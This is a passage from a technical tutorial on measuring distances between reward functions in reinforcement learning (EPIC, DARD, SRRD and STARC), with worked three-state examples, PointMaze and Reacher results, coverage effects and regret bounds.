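For the move from C to A, the canonical reward is $-4 + 0.5 \times 2 - (-2) - 0 = -1$. Across all nine moves, each starting state has the same row, with −1 for entering A, −1 for entering B and 2 for entering C. The intended reward also has this row. The hand-written reward averages 2 from every state, so each of its canonical rows is −2, 1, 1.

| Pair of rewards | Pearson distance before canonicalisation | Distance afterwards |
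|---|---|---|
| Learned and intended | 0.33 | 0 |
| Learned and hand-written | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Hand-written and intended | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Canonicalisation reduces the distance between the learned and intended rewards from 0.33 to 0. The distance between the two proxies, which is the only one the engineer can measure in practice, hardly changes, but the gaps for individual moves do. The two canonical proxies happen to have the same spread, so we can subtract them directly. The hand-written reward minus the learned one is 2 for every move into B and −1 for every other move. The move from C to A no longer looks as suspicious as staying at B, and the largest gaps now all involve the designer's mistake.

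A distance of 0.5 can be compared with results from larger tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC to compare reward programs written by language models with the rewards that came with two sets of simulated robot tasks. Random rewards had typical distances of 0.65 on the first set and 0.74 on the second, close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated numbers. On the first set, the rewards from three of the four automated design methods had distances of about 0.2. Researchers also use EPIC to check learned rewards against a known one, as in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026).

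### Where the correction can fail

The example used the same discount factor for the shaping and the canonicalisation. If the engineer canonicalises with 0.9 instead of 0.5, part of the shaping remains, and the distance between the learned and intended rewards is 0.18 instead of 0. The engineer should use the discount factor that the agent trains with. Shaping designed for another factor then counts as a real difference, because the theorem does not guarantee that it is harmless.

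Adding a constant to the reward can change behaviour in tasks that end. In the walking task from the previous section, adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the agent avoid the goal forever. The Pearson distance ignores constants, so EPIC doesn't detect this change if the data contain only ordinary steps. The engineer has to include the finished state in the data, where the agent stays and collects 0 from then on. The 2 isn't added there, so the change is no longer constant across the data.

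The averages also cover moves that can't happen. The agent in the three-state world can never go straight from A to C, so people can't have judged that move, and the network's output for it is a guess. If the network gives 14 for it instead of 5, no agent's behaviour changes, but the learned reward's distance from the intended one rises from 0 to 0.34. Comparing the canonical rewards on only the four possible moves raises the distance further, to 0.40, because the 14 still enters the average for leaving A and so shifts the canonical values of possible moves.

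*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* makes this objection to EPIC and proposes a variant, DARD, which averages mostly over moves the environment allows. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD and a later family of distances called STARC. Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves because a different environment might allow them. That is a good argument for a formula, because its designer can say what the reward for such a move should be, but it is weaker for a network that has never had data on the move.

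Missing transitions cause a related problem when the engineer has only a log of past rewards and can't run the reward functions on new transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, took a constant reward in a world with eight states and shaped it with random potentials 1,000 times. Canonicalisation should turn every version into 0, and with complete data it did. The canonical value of the move they tracked had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77 percent were missing. The usual estimate divides by the number of transitions a complete data set would have, so gaps in the log distort each state's average differently. An error that was the same for every transition would do no harm, because it would not change the correlation.

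### Rewards that agree on the best policy but are not equivalent

An engineer could instead train one agent on each reward and compare their behaviour. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and give two objections besides the computation it requires. Training can fail, which makes a good reward look bad, and the test environment may not expose a bad reward's mistakes. Suppose a person ranks three destinations and the learned reward swaps the second and third. The agent still goes to the first, but if the first is closed in a later environment, the agent goes to the person's least favourite.

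"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" illustrates the difference with small grid worlds of nine squares. Two of its rewards, Sparse and Dense, look very different when drawn on the grid, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, have an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though agents trained on them behave identically as long as every move goes where the agent intends. If the floor is slippery, the two rewards have different best policies. The best policy for Cliff is then to accept a penalty of 1 and walk along the top row, because the middle row runs beside squares with a penalty of 4.

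The three-state world has a similar pair of rewards. Moving on is still best under the reward from the previous section that adds 1 for every step spent staying at B, and its EPIC distance from the intended reward is about 0.11. If the move from B to C works only one time in five and otherwise sends the agent back to A, the agent should still keep trying under the intended reward, since staying brings nothing. Under the other reward, staying is worth 2 and trying about 0.77, so the agent should stay.

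So a positive EPIC distance doesn't show that two rewards lead to different behaviour in the environment being studied. A distance of 0 is much more informative if the data are broad enough, because equivalent rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Under certain conditions on the data, a small distance also limits how much regret is possible.

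### Two simpler measures

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives. One of them, episode return correlation, adds up each reward over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. It is easy to program, and it works if all episodes start in the same state and either end in the same state or run long enough for discounting to remove the last potential. Otherwise the leftover $-\Phi(s_0)$ varies from episode to episode. For example, four long episodes in the three-state world might start twice from A and twice from B, with the agent either going round repeatedly or stopping at B. The intended returns are 1.71, 0, 3.43 and 0, and the learned returns are 1.71, 0, 1.43 and −2. The distance is 0.35 even though the two rewards are equivalent. With strong enough potentials, shaping can change this distance to almost any value.

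The other alternative, nearest point in equivalence class, looks for the rescaled and shaped version of the first reward that is closest to the second. It divides the remaining gap by the gap left when the first reward is zero everywhere, so the result doesn't depend on the second reward's scale. In a small world, a computer can find the nearest version exactly. In larger ones, it has to train a neural network to find the potentials, and the training may not reach the best answer. In two simulated robot tasks, the estimates often exceeded 1, the measure's true maximum.

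EPIC can be estimated from samples alone. For each transition in one batch, the program averages the rewards for leaving $s$ and for leaving $s'$ over a second batch of states and actions, then correlates the results. The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the batch sizes, so two batches of 32,768 samples require about a billion. This is quick for a short formula but may be slow for a large network.

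The group tested all three measures on PointMass, in which an agent on a line accelerates left or right to reach the centre. One reward gives 1 for being within 0.05 of the centre. Another adds shaping based on the agent's distance from the centre, so the correct distance between the two rewards is 0. The times are for 25 comparisons.

| Method | Distance for the equivalent pair | Computing time |
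|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Less than 0.001 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Episode return correlation | 0.56 | 23 minutes |
| Nearest equivalent reward | 0.58 | 8 hours 16 minutes |
| Training policies instead | – | 4 hours 6 minutes |

Finding the nearest equivalent reward was the slowest method, although the 31 hours given in the paper's main text doesn't match its table of running times. A rougher version of EPIC with 4,096 samples per batch took 17 seconds. Its 95 percent confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide, compared with up to 0.32 for the nearest equivalent reward.

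Comparing episode returns revealed a similarity that EPIC missed. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between each running reward and the hand-written backflip formula from OpenAI's experiment, as if the rewards were unrelated. Episode return correlation gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction, forward or backward. It takes little enough compute to run alongside EPIC when all episodes start in the same state, but a large distance on this measure alone may only reflect shaping.

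## Choosing the states and actions to compare

The previous section counted all nine moves in the three-state world equally. Real data come from some agent's behaviour, so the distance between two rewards depends on what that agent did.

Suppose the designer makes a smaller mistake and writes a formula that gives 3 for entering C, 3 for staying at B and 0 for everything else. An agent trained on it still loops at B forever, with a regret of 3.43. The table shows how the EPIC distance between this formula and the learned reward, which is equivalent to the intended reward, varies with the coverage distribution. The averages in EPIC's canonicalisation still cover all nine moves.

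| What the recorded agent does at B | Share of transitions from B to B | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0 | 0.12 |
| Stays half the time | 25% | 0.54 |
| Stays nine times in ten | 75% | 0.72 |
| Never leaves | 100% | Undefined |

The mistake barely shows in data from an expert who always moves on, because the formula and the intended reward are identical on every move the expert makes. The distance is above 0 only because EPIC's averages include staying at B. Each reward function gives an agent that never leaves B the same reward at every step, so the correlation is undefined on that agent's data.

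### Whose behaviour to use

Random behaviour is easy to record and tries every action, but it seldom reaches states that require skill to reach. An expert reaches them by a narrow route and rarely makes the mistakes that a new policy will make. A mixture of random and expert actions visits more of the states around that route. The policy in training is the most likely to find a transition that the reward overrates, because it is trained to seek high reward. But it may find that transition late, and its data may then contain little else. Its behaviour also changes during training, so the engineer has to keep collecting data.

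Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions. A test that treats a reward as a black box cannot detect a fault on transitions it doesn't include, and training a policy and watching it has the same limit. Their regret guarantee requires the data to include every transition that the best policy for either reward would make. The guarantee is tightest when the data resemble what those two policies do, but finding the policies usually takes the training that the comparison was meant to avoid.

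*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole trajectories. It compares how a learned reward and a known one rank a large, diverse set of them. A trained policy's behaviour would test only the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, and training any policy on the paper's long tasks took substantial resources.

### Four learned rewards in PointMaze

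Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. A known function served as the intended reward and generated all the training data. They fitted four reward models:

- Regression learned to predict the intended reward from transitions labelled with its value.
- The preference model learned from comparisons of clips five steps long.
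- Two models used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. One scored only states, and the other scored states and actions.

In AIRL, a policy called the generator learns to imitate the demonstrations while the reward model learns to tell the generator's attempts from the demonstrations. AIRL's results varied a lot between runs, so the group kept the best of five runs.

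They then measured each model's EPIC distance from the intended reward on random behaviour, expert behaviour and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, the agent had a 5 percent chance at each step of switching between random and expert actions, so it typically spent about 20 steps on one before switching. Finally, they trained policies from scratch on each reward, nine times in the original maze and nine times in a maze with the wall moved. The table shows distances multiplied by 1,000, so two unrelated rewards would score about 707. Returns are measured under the intended reward, and values closer to zero are better.

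| Reward used for training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

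For these four models, the choice of data hardly mattered. Each model's distance varied by less than a factor of two, and their ranking by distance never changed. The two with small distances trained good policies even in the altered maze. With the wall moved, the preference reward produced better policies than the intended reward, so a difference of a point or two probably reflects how well training went.

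The simpler measures from the previous section depended much more on the data. The distance to the nearest equivalent reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL model as for the preference model under random behaviour, but only twice as large under expert behaviour. The same ratio for episode return correlation fell from 22 to about 1.5.

In the original maze, the generators trained alongside the AIRL rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as a policy trained on the intended reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generators made but not on those a policy makes early in training. A generator also starts out untrained, but it learns from the reward model as the model changes. By the end, the generator mostly behaves competently, and little in AIRL training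 keeps the reward accurate for the poor moves it no longer makes. A new policy starts with those moves and has only the final reward to learn from.

So an engineer who judged the AIRL rewards by their generators would have approved both. Engineers can use data from the policy in training to find what that policy is exploiting now, but not to tell whether the reward will work for another policy.

### The Mirage reward

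Gleave and colleagues also wrote a reward, Mirage, to defeat their own method. It equals the intended reward everywhere except near one state, the "mirage", where it gives more reward than the goal does. That state is far from the start and on the other side of the wall, so random behaviour rarely reaches it, and the expert has no reason to go there. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

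| Coverage | Mirage's EPIC distance × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 |
| Expert | 0.05 |
| Mixture | 397 |

Mirage was indistinguishable from the intended reward on expert data, and on random data it looked better than the regression model, the best of the four learned rewards. The mixture revealed Mirage's flaw because the expert actions took the agent around the wall and the random ones then made it stray from the path to the goal. The switch between expert and random actions has to happen within an episode. Pooling random episodes with expert episodes would have helped much less, since neither kind often reaches the mirage.

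The random data did contain a warning, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Mirage's distance ran from 3.5 to 35.2. For the four learned rewards, the interval's limits were within 1 percent of the average. An interval as wide as Mirage's suggests that a few rare transitions account for most of the disagreement and that the engineer should collect more of them. The expert data gave no useful warning, because even the interval's upper limit was only 0.09.

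Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined random behaviour to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression model's distance rose to 705, above the preference model's 463 and one AIRL model's 558. Sampling states and next states independently, which produces physically impossible jumps, raised the distances of the two good models but did not change the order of the four models. Neither kind of data revealed the flaw in the Mirage reward.

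### Transitions that cannot happen

Broad coverage is less useful when one of the rewards is a fitted network, because the network's outputs on impossible moves are arbitrary and EPIC includes those outputs in its averages. In the three-state world, five of the nine moves are impossible.

In larger worlds, nearly all pairs of states are impossible transitions. In an example from Nyanhongo and colleagues, a grid with 100 squares has 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that one wrong output distorts EPIC's canonicalisation less when it averages over more states and actions, but this helps little if most of the outputs in the average are wrong.

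### DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* keeps EPIC's final correlation but changes the averages. Its Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a transition model, a program that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The transformed reward is

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma L(s') - L(s) - \gamma\bar{L}(s,s')$$

This has the form of EPIC's formula, but $L(s)$ is now the average reward, over a wide range of actions in $s$, for moving to a state $S'$ that the model predicts. $L(s')$ is the same average for $s'$, and $S''$ is a state that could follow $s'$. The last term averages the rewards for moving from an $S'$ to an $S''$. EPIC instead draws all these next states from the whole data set. Potential shaping still cancels, for the same reason as in EPIC.

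The last term can still pair states that never follow one another, because $S''$ follows $s'$ but not necessarily $S'$. In the three-state world, DARD uses three of the five impossible moves (B to A, C to B and C to C) but not A to C, so the wrong output of 14 from the previous section has no effect, and the distance between the learned and intended rewards stays at 0. In continuous environments, the states in the last term are at least close together, so a reward model is less likely to give absurd values for them.

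DARD assumes that the agent's dynamics will stay roughly the same, while EPIC does not. This assumption is reasonable for a robot arm, which will remain unable to jump instantly from one position to another.

The researchers tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a random goal while avoiding other balls. Reacher is a robot arm that has to touch a target. The reward models, apart from the intended reward itself, were versions of the intended reward with potential shaping, or networks trained to reproduce it:

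- One formula gave the shaped reward for possible moves and random noise for impossible ones.
- One regression model trained on ordinary transitions, and another on shuffled transitions of the kind EPIC uses.
- A preference model learned from comparisons based on the intended return.

Each distance below is multiplied by 1,000 and rounded, with random coverage before the slash and expert coverage after it. Higher returns are better.

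| Reward | Balls, DARD | Balls, EPIC | Balls, return | Reacher, DARD | Reacher, EPIC | Reacher, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0 / 0 | 642 / 601 | 12.2 | 0 / 0 | 529 / 221 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 12 / 10 | 14 / 6 | 11.9 | 31 / 130 | 27 / 61 | 80.4 |
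| Regression, ordinary data | 28 / 13 | 690 / 613 | 12.0 | 50 / 184 | 182 / 175 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 / 60 | 697 / 650 | 10.8 | 64 / 251 | 165 / 170 | 32.8 |

The clearest comparison is between the two regression models in Bouncing Balls. Both train policies equally well, but EPIC puts one close to the intended reward and the other almost as far away as an unrelated reward, because only the first was trained on the kind of transition EPIC evaluates them on. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference model ahead of ordinary regression, although policies trained with the preference model received less than half as much reward. DARD ranks these two correctly under both kinds of coverage.

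The sizes of DARD's distances are much less informative. Under random coverage, a distance of 110 in Bouncing Balls came with a small loss of return, while a distance of 64 in Reacher came with a disastrous one. Distances also change with coverage. The regression model's distance in Reacher rose from 50 to 184 with expert data. An engineer can use DARD to rank reward models within one environment and one data set, but has no basis for a universal threshold.

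In another test, the researchers generated 128 rewards for Reacher by randomly weighting its three terms: distance from the target, the size of the action and a bonus for reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. The action-size term affected the DARD distance much more under random coverage than it would under expert coverage, because an expert makes mostly small movements near the target. Some rewards therefore had a large DARD distance even though their policies did well by moving the arm violently for a few steps and then keeping it on the target to collect the bonus.

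### Errors in the transition model, and rewards that barely change

A transition model can be a learned network. Using one made little difference to DARD in most tests, but in Reacher with expert data the regression model's distance fell from 184 to 143. The transition network predicted movements that were too large, which carried the arm clearly out of the target zone and left fewer of the borderline cases where the reward models disagreed most.

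DARD will not separate two rewards that are equivalent on every transition, even if its transition model is wrong. But errors in the model can make DARD miss a real difference. Collisions are rare in driving data, for example, so a transition model may never predict one, and DARD may then treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only on collisions. It will still detect the difference if the coverage distribution contains collisions, because the term $R(s,a,s')$ uses the recorded transition.

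DARD has another weakness, which is easiest to see when a reward depends only on the next state. If $f(s')$ is that reward, two terms cancel and the formula becomes

$$f(s') - \mathbb{E}[f(S')]$$

Subtracting the average reward of the alternative next states from the reward of the actual next state gives how much better the actual one was. If a robot moves a millimetre at each step and its reward depends on its distance from a goal, every alternative has almost the same reward. The subtraction then removes nearly all of the signal and leaves the reward model's noise.

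PointMaze has this problem. A regression model had a DARD distance of 195 under random coverage and 480 under expert coverage, while its EPIC distances were 15 and 34. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring states differed more, the DARD distances fell to 16 and 48. EPIC also had an advantage in PointMaze because the intended reward does not depend on the next state. The reward models learned not to depend on it either, so impossible next states did little harm.

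In the three-state world, the signal disappears completely. The designer's original formula gives 3 for entering either B or C, so both of the agent's options at B are worth the same at the next step. Everywhere else the agent has only one option. DARD therefore turns the formula into 0 on all four possible moves, which leaves no correlation to calculate. EPIC gives a distance of 0.50 for the same comparison. The formula's mistake matters only because the agent must use a step after C to return to A for no reward, and DARD's subtraction removes that effect.

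### SRRD, for incomplete logs

Transitions missing from a log distort DARD's averages as well as EPIC's. They may be missing because nobody collected enough data or because the environment doesn't allow them. Nyanhongo and colleagues designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) to handle missing transitions.

SRRD's transformed reward has eight terms. Here $\bar{R}(X,Y)$ is the average reward for moving from a state in $X$ to a state in $Y$:

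$$\begin{aligned}R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma\bar{R}(s',S_1) - \bar{R}(s,S_2) - \gamma\bar{R}(S_3,S_4)\\ &+ \gamma\left[\bar{R}(S_3,S_6) - \bar{R}(S_2,S_6)\right]\\ &+ \gamma^2\left[\bar{R}(S_1,S_5) - \bar{R}(S_4,S_5)\right]\end{aligned}$$

| Set | States it contains |
|---|---|
| $S_1$ | States that follow $s'$ |
| $S_2$ | States that follow $s$, except those that end an episode |
| $S_3$ | States where any recorded transition starts |
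| $S_4$ | States that follow those in $S_3$ |
| $S_5$ | States that follow those in $S_1$ |
| $S_6$ | States that follow those in $S_2$ |

The top line resembles EPIC and DARD. It lets $s$ and $s'$ have different successors, as DARD does, but takes its general average over the whole log, as EPIC does. By itself this combination wouldn't remove shaping. If $\bar{\Phi}_i$ is the average potential of the states in $S_i$, it would leave

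$$\gamma\left(\bar{\Phi}_3 - \bar{\Phi}_2\right) + \gamma^2\left(\bar{\Phi}_1 - \bar{\Phi}_4\right)$$

Each of the four added terms is a reward for leaving one of these sets, so it contains that set's potential with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. The added terms also include the potentials of the states where those moves end. Two of the moves end in $S_5$ and two in $S_6$, and the potentials in each pair have opposite signs, so they cancel as well.

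In most of the terms, the second set consists of states that actually follow those in the first, so the log is likely to contain many of the moves. The exceptions are the moves from $S_3$ to $S_6$ and from $S_4$ to $S_5$, but the log should still contain some of these because $S_3$ includes all of $S_2$ and $S_4$ includes all of $S_1$.

Nyanhongo and colleagues support the design with upper limits on the remaining shaping error, relative to the size of the rewards. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the limits are $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD. These limits overstate SRRD's advantage, because the leftover shaping is at most $2M$ for all three methods. The limits differ only because the proof divides by the largest possible sum of the remaining terms, and SRRD has more terms. Nyanhongo and colleagues caution that the order may not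 hold in practice.

Their experiments are better evidence. On a 20-by-20 grid and a grid version of Bouncing Balls, they took a reward and a shaped copy of it, drew a separate sample of transitions for each, and measured the distance between them, which should be 0. They repeated this 200 times at each level of coverage. When occasional random jumps made every transition possible, SRRD's distance approached 0 with less data than DARD's or EPIC's, and the others caught up as coverage grew. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10 percent no matter how long it ran. SRRD did best there too, while EPIC did barely better than correlating the raw rewards.

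They also tested whether they could use the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. A classifier labelled each reward based on its nearest labelled neighbours, with distance measured by SRRD, DARD, EPIC or the raw correlation. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, each with one kind of hand-written reward and three kinds of learned reward.

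| Rewards to classify | Raw correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone combat, game score | 67.1% | 67.2% | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5% | 67.4% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| StarCraft II, AIRL | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Hospital records, AIRL | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24, usually by a few percentage points. This is only indirect evidence that SRRD helps find a faulty proxy, because rewards from one agent can resemble each other and all be wrong.

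### Where SRRD fails

SRRD removes only potential shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise up to five times as large as the biggest reward, all three methods did about as badly as the raw correlation. With noise no larger than the biggest reward, SRRD kept some of its advantage.

It can also fail to remove much of the shaping. In a test on a 15-by-15 grid, the rewards compared were all shaped samples of a single reward that AIRL had learned, so the distance should have been 0. SRRD gave about 0.58 even with every possible transition in the data. With samples from different policies it ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, and EPIC and DARD gave between 0.63 and 0.70. A distance of 0.6 on a log like this is therefore not evidence that two rewards disagree.

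Before comparing two proxies, an engineer can add random potential shaping to one of them and measure the shaped version's distance from the original on the same log, repeating this with several sets of potentials. The distance should ideally be zero, so whatever remains comes from the method and the missing data. A gap between the two proxies is hard to interpret unless it is clearly larger than this remaining distance.

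Dividing each sum by the number of transitions in the log, rather than the number a complete log would have, may reduce the error. This generally improved all three methods when data were sparse, and SRRD remained the best of the three. Estimating the missing rewards by regression may also help. It improved results when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but worsened them for sinusoidal and random rewards. If the engineer still has the reward model, they can use it to compute rewards directly for possible transitions missing from the log.

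### Which method suits which data

| What the engineer has | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two formulas, or reward models trained on shuffled transitions | EPIC | Rare faults outside the coverage distribution |
| A reward model, a good simulator and stable dynamics | DARD | Neighbouring transitions with nearly equal rewards |
| A reward model and very short time steps | EPIC, or DARD with longer steps | Arbitrary outputs on impossible moves |
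| Only a log of transitions and rewards | SRRD | Leftover shaping that looks like disagreement |

The choice between these methods may depend on computing time. If the engineer compares $N$ transitions and uses $M$ samples for the averages, EPIC needs about $N \times M$ reward evaluations, while DARD and SRRD need about $N \times M^2$. The DARD experiments used 100,000 transitions but only 64 sampled actions in Bouncing Balls and 16 in Reacher, or about 410 million and 26 million evaluations respectively. SRRD also needs discrete states and actions, so in continuous tasks the engineer has to group similar ones first, which may hide a rare fault.

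Whichever method the engineer chooses, the data should include episodes that switch between competent and random actions, since those episodes exposed Mirage. It also helps to add behaviour from policies trained on each proxy, if any exist, because each policy will favour the states and actions that its own reward scores too highly. The engineer should report the distance for each source of data as well as for the mixture. Mirage's distance rose from 17 to 397 when the coverage changed, and a single pooled number would have hidden that the disagreement came from one small part of the maze.

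## What a distance says about lost performance

In PointMaze, policies trained on learned rewards at EPIC distances of 0.026 and 0.057 from the intended reward performed well, and those trained on rewards at 0.40 and 0.89 performed badly. An engineer can't infer from these results how much performance would be lost at a distance of 0.2, or what the same distance would mean in another task. Several theorems connect distance with regret, but their guarantees depend heavily on the data and the environment.

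### EPIC's regret bound

Suppose one agent follows the best policy for a reward $R$, and another follows the best policy for a second reward at an EPIC distance of $D$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the second agent's regret, measured by $R$, is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ is the overall size of the rewards, and $K$ is the coverage constant. For each transition that either best policy makes, the engineer divides the probability of making it at a given step by its probability under the coverage distribution. $K$ is the largest of these ratios.

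In the three-state world, each best policy makes one particular move with certainty at every step. If all nine moves have equal shares of the coverage distribution, $K$ is therefore 9. The intended reward has a root mean square of about 1.73, and the designer's original formula, which gives 3 for entering B or C, is 0.50 away from it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound is

$$\frac{16 \times 9 \times 1.73}{1-0.5} \times 0.50 \approx 249$$

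The agent loses 3.43 when it starts at B, which is the most it could lose. The bound would rule out a loss that large only if the distance were below about 0.007.

Rare transitions make the bound looser. If staying at B accounts for one transition in a thousand, $K$ is at least 1,000 for a formula whose best policy stays there. If the data contain no such transition, no value of $K$ is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. This is why the EPIC distance in the previous section, measured on data from an agent that never stays at B, could be only 0.12 even though the regret was the maximum possible.

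Covering every transition equally also loosens the bound. A grid with 100 squares and four actions has 40,000 combinations of square, action and next square, so $K$ can reach 40,000. If each action has only one possible outcome, keeping just the possible transitions reduces $K$ to 400. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound still multiplies the distance by 640,000 times the size of the reward. Gleave and colleagues found a much closer relationship in practice, with EPIC distance and regret rising and falling together as their reward models trained in PointMaze.

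An engineer with two proxies can use the bound to calculate the most learned reward an agent could lose by following the formula's best policy, or the most formula reward it could lose by following the network's best policy. The bound doesn't limit the loss of intended reward, because both proxies may be wrong in the same way. But if the engineer has inspected the formula and trusts it, a small enough distance justifies some trust in the network. Gleave and colleagues suggest the same approach for groups of similar reward models, with people closely studying one model from each group.

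A large distance between two proxies shows that at least one is far from the intended reward. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the proxies can't exceed the sum of their distances from the intended reward. If they are 0.50 apart, at least one is 0.25 or more from the intended reward, though the engineer can't tell which. But no distance guarantees that regret will be above zero in every environment. If an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, every policy earns the same and regret is always zero.

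### Low average error, high regret

Engineers often judge a learned reward by its average error on test data. This measure has the same weakness as a distance measured on data with poor coverage. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

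The three-state world shows how both results can be true. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 3 for staying at B, and the test data come from an agent that rarely stays there.

| Share of test data spent staying at B | Average error of the faulty reward | Regret after training on it | Average error that would be low enough to prevent regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.43 | 0.17 |
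| 1% | 0.03 | 3.43 | 0.017 |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 3.43 | 0.0017 |

The average error falls from row to row only because the test data contain fewer examples of the mistake. The trained agent always stays at B, so the average error on its own behaviour is 3 in every row. The last column follows from the earlier result that staying becomes the best choice only when its reward exceeds about 1.71. If the average error is less than 1.71 times the share of data spent staying, the agent will move on even in the worst case, where all the error falls on staying.

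An average error of 0.003 is therefore safe in the first row and disastrous in the last. To interpret a test error, an engineer needs to know how often the data contain the transitions that training will favour.

A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving too far from the one that produced the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that similar problems persist with such penalties. The learned reward can have a very large error on a rare transition while adding little to the average error, and the extra reward from that transition can outweigh the penalty.

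### How STARC compares two rewards

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) propose STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances with a stronger guarantee for one known environment. Skalse and Abate use the same family in their theory of inverse reinforcement learning.

Like EPIC, STARC is unaffected by scale and potential shaping. It is also unaffected by *redistribution over next states*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. The earlier rewards of 11 and −9 for two equally likely outcomes are a redistribution of 1 and 1. Changing the reward for an impossible transition is also redistribution, because its probability is zero. Two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling.

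STARC has three steps. The first is canonicalisation, and the most practical version starts with any fixed policy $\pi$. If $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy, the canonical reward is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right] - V^\pi(s)$$

where $S'$ is a next state that the action can produce. The formula gives how much better it is to take action $a$ now and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. Skalse and colleagues call it Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL).

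In the three-state world, suppose $\pi$ moves on from B or stays there with equal probability. Under the intended reward, being at B is worth about 2.18 and being at C about 0.55. Moving on from B has a canonical reward of $3 + 0.5 \times 0.55 - 2.18 = 1.09$, and staying has $0 + 0.5 \times 2.18 - 2.18 = -1.09$. The moves from A and C get 0 because the agent has no choice there.

The second step, normalisation, divides the canonical rewards by their overall size. The third step measures the distance between the normalised rewards. The usual Euclidean distance ranges from 0 to 2 here.

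| Reward | Staying at B | Moving on | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −1.09 | 1.09 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Learned | −1.09 | 1.09 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Hand-written | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.71, −0.71 |

The STARC distance between the learned reward and the intended one is 0, and the hand-written reward is at the maximum distance of 2 from both. EPIC's scale is half as long, so its distance of 0.50 for the hand-written reward corresponds to 1 on STARC's scale. STARC gives the larger distance because the hand-written reward reverses the only choice the agent has, and so ranks all policies in the opposite order. If the learned network gives an absurd value for the impossible move from A to C, the STARC distance doesn't change.

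The result applies only to this environment. The reward that adds 1 for every step spent staying at B has a STARC distance of 0 from the intended reward. In the earlier variant, where the move from B to C works only one time in five, the distance is 2 because the two rewards favour opposite choices at B. The EPIC distance is about 0.11 in both cases because its calculation doesn't use how often the move works.

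### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues prove two properties for every STARC distance $d$. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's value under two rewards, and let $\Delta_1$ be the difference in $J_1$ between the best and worst policies. Suppose training on the second reward replaces $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$, so that $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$. A distance is *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all such rewards and policies,

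$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Delta_1\,d$$

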